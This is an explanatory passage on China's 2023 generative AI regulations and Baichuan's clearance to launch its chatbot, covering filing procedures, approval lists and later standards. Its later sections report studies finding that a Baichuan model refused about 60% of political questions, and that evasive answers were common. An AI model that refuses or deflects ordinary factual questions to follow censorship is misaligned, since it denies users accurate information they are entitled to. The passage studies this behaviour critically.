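The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; English translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws) apply to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Baichuan could therefore train a model without falling under the Measures, but once it offered the model to the public, its duties also covered how it had trained the model. Under Article 22, a company that offers its model through an API is also a provider.

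The CAC's April draft was stricter than the final version. According to the Library of Congress' *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*, it would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. It also would have made providers register users' real identities, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version dropped the identity rule and the fine, and requires an assessment only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators can still punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

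### Content, training data and users

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, including prosperity, democracy and patriotism. It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. It also bans violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information".

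These rules are harder to follow for a chatbot than for a news site, because a language model writes a new answer to every question and no editor can check each one before the user sees it. The Measures do not define what harms the nation's image, so a cautious company has a reason to make its model refuse more than the law requires. Search makes compliance harder still, because a model that draws on web pages can repeat banned content that was not in its training text.

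The rule on accuracy is milder. Providers must take "effective measures" to make their output more accurate and reliable, so a single hallucination is not automatically a violation. Baichuan could reasonably have presented its search system as one such measure.

Article 7 requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also work to improve the data's accuracy and diversity. The final text keeps the lawful-source requirement, so the Library of Congress overstates the change from the draft when it reports that providers are no longer held responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources.

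Under Article 8, a company that has people label data must give them clear rules, train them and check samples of their work. These requirements would have covered the people who annotated questions and answers for Baichuan's search system, and probably those who compared answers for RLHF.

Baichuan never told the public how much text it used to train Baichuan-53B, but it could not have withheld this if regulators asked for it. Article 19 allows them to demand an explanation of the training data's sources, scale and types, the labelling rules, and how the algorithm works. (The English translation has "models" where the official Chinese text has "scale".) Officials who learn trade secrets this way must keep them confidential.

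Once a service is running, the provider is legally responsible for its content as the producer. It must sign an agreement with registered users, protect what they type, avoid collecting unnecessary personal information and handle complaints. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the matter to the authorities. If it finds someone using the service for illegal activities, it must act against that user, for example with a warning or a suspension, keep records and report the activity to the authorities.

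### The security assessment and the algorithm filing

Under Article 17, the main procedural requirement, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. The Measures do not define the phrase. A week after they took effect, Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan of the Chinese law firm Han Kun published the company guide *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). For a definition, they looked to 2018 rules that list forums, blogs, chat rooms, live streaming and similar services. In their experience, officials read the phrase broadly, and a service open to unspecified users could qualify even without a comment function.

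The two lawyers describe the algorithm filing as follows:

1. The company registers its own details on the CAC's filing website, including a document on how it manages responsibility for the security of its algorithms.
2. It then submits details of the algorithm, with a self-assessment report covering its organisation, internal rules and security measures.
3. It also describes the product and its functions.

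The CAC had 30 working days to process a filing. In practice it often asked for corrections, and the procedure usually took two to three months. The CAC published completed filings in batches, also about two to three months apart.

The security assessment was less clearly defined. The lawyers Xie and Zhao found no detailed rules for assessing generative AI, but in practice the reviews were already thorough, covering staffing, data security, daily operation, account management and content screening. The police and the industry ministry also ran their own assessments, so the CAC was not necessarily the only authority involved. Xie and Zhao could not yet tell whether the government would merge these assessments.

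### Whether Baichuan could have stayed outside the rules

Baichuan might have qualified for an exemption because it had presented Baichuan-53B mainly as a model for businesses, or because its chat service was only in testing until the end of August. According to Xie and Zhao, neither ground was automatically enough for an exemption.

Selling to a business could still count as serving the public if the customer used the model to answer questions from the public, as in a customer-service chatbot. Wang planned something close to this, with service firms connecting Baichuan's model to their clients' systems. A firm that built a product on someone else's API could also count as a provider. Companies that supplied the underlying technology also had to file under earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for content that algorithms generate or alter. Baichuan would therefore probably have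 had to file even if it had only supplied its model to other companies.

The lawyers warned that a test with enough users might already count as a public service. Baichuan did not publish how many people were in its test, so it is unclear how close it came to that point. The exemption would have ended anyway when the company opened the chat page to everyone.

### The opening on 31 August

News of the first clearances came at around 11 p.m. on 30 August, when Baidu announced that its chatbot, Ernie Bot, was open to all, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*. Baichuan announced on 31 August that it had completed the filing, and invited users to its website to try the model for answering questions and writing text.

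Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists eight organisations:

| City | Organisation | Service or model |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Baidu | Ernie Bot |
| Beijing | ByteDance | Yunque |
| Beijing | Zhipu AI | GLM |
| Beijing | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zidong Taichu |
| Beijing | Baichuan Intelligence | Baichuan Large Model |
| Shanghai | SenseTime | SenseNova |
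| Shanghai | MiniMax | ABAB |
| Shanghai | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Intern |

Global Times' *China approves first batch of AI language models* (2023) gives a higher count, with 11 models "reportedly" approved, and Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* gives the same total. The two counts are compatible if the list of eight covered only Beijing and Shanghai. In *AI-powered LLMs now open to public* (2023), Fan reports that iFlytek, a speech-technology company based in Hefei, also said it was in the first group, although Pandaily explicitly excludes it. Alibaba's cloud division told Fan that it expected local departments to release the initial list within a week. Baichuan is on the list of eight, so the disagreement does not affect its clearance.

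Baichuan confirmed to Bloomberg that it had government approval. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) relies partly on unnamed sources, and the CAC did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. On 1 September the CAC published its second list of deep-synthesis algorithm filings, which Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* links to permission for Chinese companies to offer chatbots. The date is consistent with Baichuan's clearance, but the company's announcement and the press reports are better evidence that it was cleared.

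"Baichuan Large Model" could refer to any of the company's models, but fairly strong circumstantial evidence suggests that it meant Baichuan-53B. On 8 August the company began testing a chat service built on the 53B model, and it did not announce a successor until 25 September. KrASIA's profile of Baichuan's entry on the list ends with Baichuan-53B as the latest model. Visit Beijing's *The first batch of large AI models open to the public* (2023), from the city's tourism site, mentions the 7B and 53B models in its account of the filing. None of these reports states which model answered users on 31 August, but switching to a smaller one would have been odd.

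### Cleared in 16 days

Baichuan opened its service 16 days after the Measures took effect. Only 12 working days passed between 15 and 30 August, far fewer than the 30 allowed for an algorithm filing and far less than the usual two to three months. The authorities therefore probably began reviewing Baichuan before 15 August, though no source confirms this.

Regulators could already act under the deep-synthesis rules, which were in force. The CAC's first list of filings under those rules, published on 20 June, had 41 algorithms, including one for Ernie Bot. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps, telling developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. In August Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said his company was working closely with regulators.

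A review of normal length ending on 30 August would have started between late May and the end of June. Baichuan was then releasing its 7B model and still several weeks from announcing the 53B one. The officials may have started with the company's internal rules and an early version of the system, and looked at the finished model later. Or they may have worked faster than usual for a group of prominent companies.

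### A filing that worked like a licence

A permit allows something that would otherwise be forbidden, whereas a filing (*beian*) records information with an authority. Article 17 of the Measures requires a filing, while Article 23 requires a permit only if another law or regulation does. Pandaily's report omits this condition, which makes it seem that every provider needed a permit.

Under the written rules, a company could launch a service before filing. Article 17 refers to the rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a company ten working days after starting a service to file. The CAC's April draft required the security assessment before launch, but Article 17 of the final version sets no time for it.

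Companies nevertheless waited for approval. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported on 31 August that only small groups of users could test a model until regulators approved it. Alibaba had applied for approval of its Tongyi Qianwen model and was waiting to launch it to the public. Bloomberg also described clearance as a condition of release. If a company cannot open its service until the authority accepts its documents, and the authority can keep asking for changes, the filing has the main practical effect of a licence. It may be worse than a licence for the applicant in one respect, since the Measures list no grounds for refusing a service.

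Officials have since come close to describing the filing as a licence. The Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) announced that a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant had "passed the review of multiple national authorities" and called it "approved for operation". The press's word "approval" is therefore legally loose but a fair description of what happened to Baichuan.

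### Political questions

The content rules would have affected users mainly through the model's refusals to answer questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They aimed to ask each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

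A Baichuan model refused most often. These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| American models | 0–2.8% |

Pan and Xu's supplement shows that the Baichuan model most often refused questions about democratic movements, including the Tiananmen protests of 1989, followed by ethnic issues, such as those concerning Uyghurs and Tibetans. It seldom refused questions about historical events, leaders or government policies. Its responses averaged 172 characters, the lowest of any model, largely because refusals are short. When it did answer, it averaged 337 characters, slightly more than Meta's Llama 2. About 8 percent of its responses were completely inaccurate, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent.

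The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This method agreed with other ways of judging refusals more than 90 percent of the time. It also counts a truthful "I do not know" as a refusal, but ignorance alone would not explain why the Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions.

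Pan and Xu identify the model only as "BaiChuan", from 2023. It was probably not Baichuan-53B. They reached the models through APIs, and Baichuan opened its API with the successor, Baichuan2-53B. They also contrast ChatGLM, which came out before the Measures took effect, with the Chinese models released afterwards. The model they tested was probably Baichuan2-53B or one of the open-weight Baichuan 2 models, which the researchers could have run themselves. The 60 percent figure therefore probably describes a closely related model, and the rate for Baichuan-53B is unknown.

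The study also does not prove that the Measures caused the refusals. ChatGLM's low refusal rate fits that explanation, but ChatGLM was also developed at a university, which may have made its developers less restrictive. Chinese training text, which already reflects decades of censorship, could explain part of the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu tested this by also asking the questions in English. The models refused somewhat less often in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. They conclude that regulation may be an important factor, and the evidence supports that cautious conclusion.

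The public website may have been more restrictive than the API. Pan and Xu tested chat services by hand and found that some shut down whole conversations, which their refusal rates do not capture. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu compared Baichuan's official site with its downloadable model in early 2024. Asked in Chinese whether China has the rule of law, the downloadable model answered that political interference can affect the legal system, while the website answered that Chinese courts exercise their power independently. Yu attributes such differences to further training and keyword filters. However, the site was probably no longer running Baichuan-53B by then, and it may have run a different model from the downloadable one, so filters may not explain the whole difference.

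Refusal rates also don't count evasive answers, such as those that send the user to official channels. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests four more recent Chinese models and finds that they gave such answers to 23 percent of political requests in Chinese but only 2 percent in English.

### What regulators specified later

Companies filing in August 2023 had no published pass mark. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the first detailed requirements in a technical document on generative AI in February 2024, six months after Baichuan's service opened. Under these requirements, providers prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors put a random sample of at least 1,000 to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable.

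The document also requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of another set on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. So a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. Pan and Xu's 60 percent can't be compared with either limit, because their questions would fall partly into each set.

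A national standard based on this document followed in 2025. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) and notes that it is much more detailed than the May 2024 draft, including procedures for keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

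There are also more kinds of filing now. A guide from the Guangzhou city government distinguishes the algorithm filing from a "large model filing", which goes first to the provincial internet office and then to the CAC. Products that call an already filed model through an API can go through a separate registration. In 2023, Xie and Zhao could only warn the makers of such products that they might count as providers.

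The numbers have grown quickly. The figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*:

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
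| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| November 2025 | 611 | 306 |

Another 48 services completed the filing in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Regulators remained interested in Baichuan after clearance. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. The CAC announced in a report on the results in Beijing, quoted by Pan and Xu, that Baichuan had "stopped using questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting text from the web.
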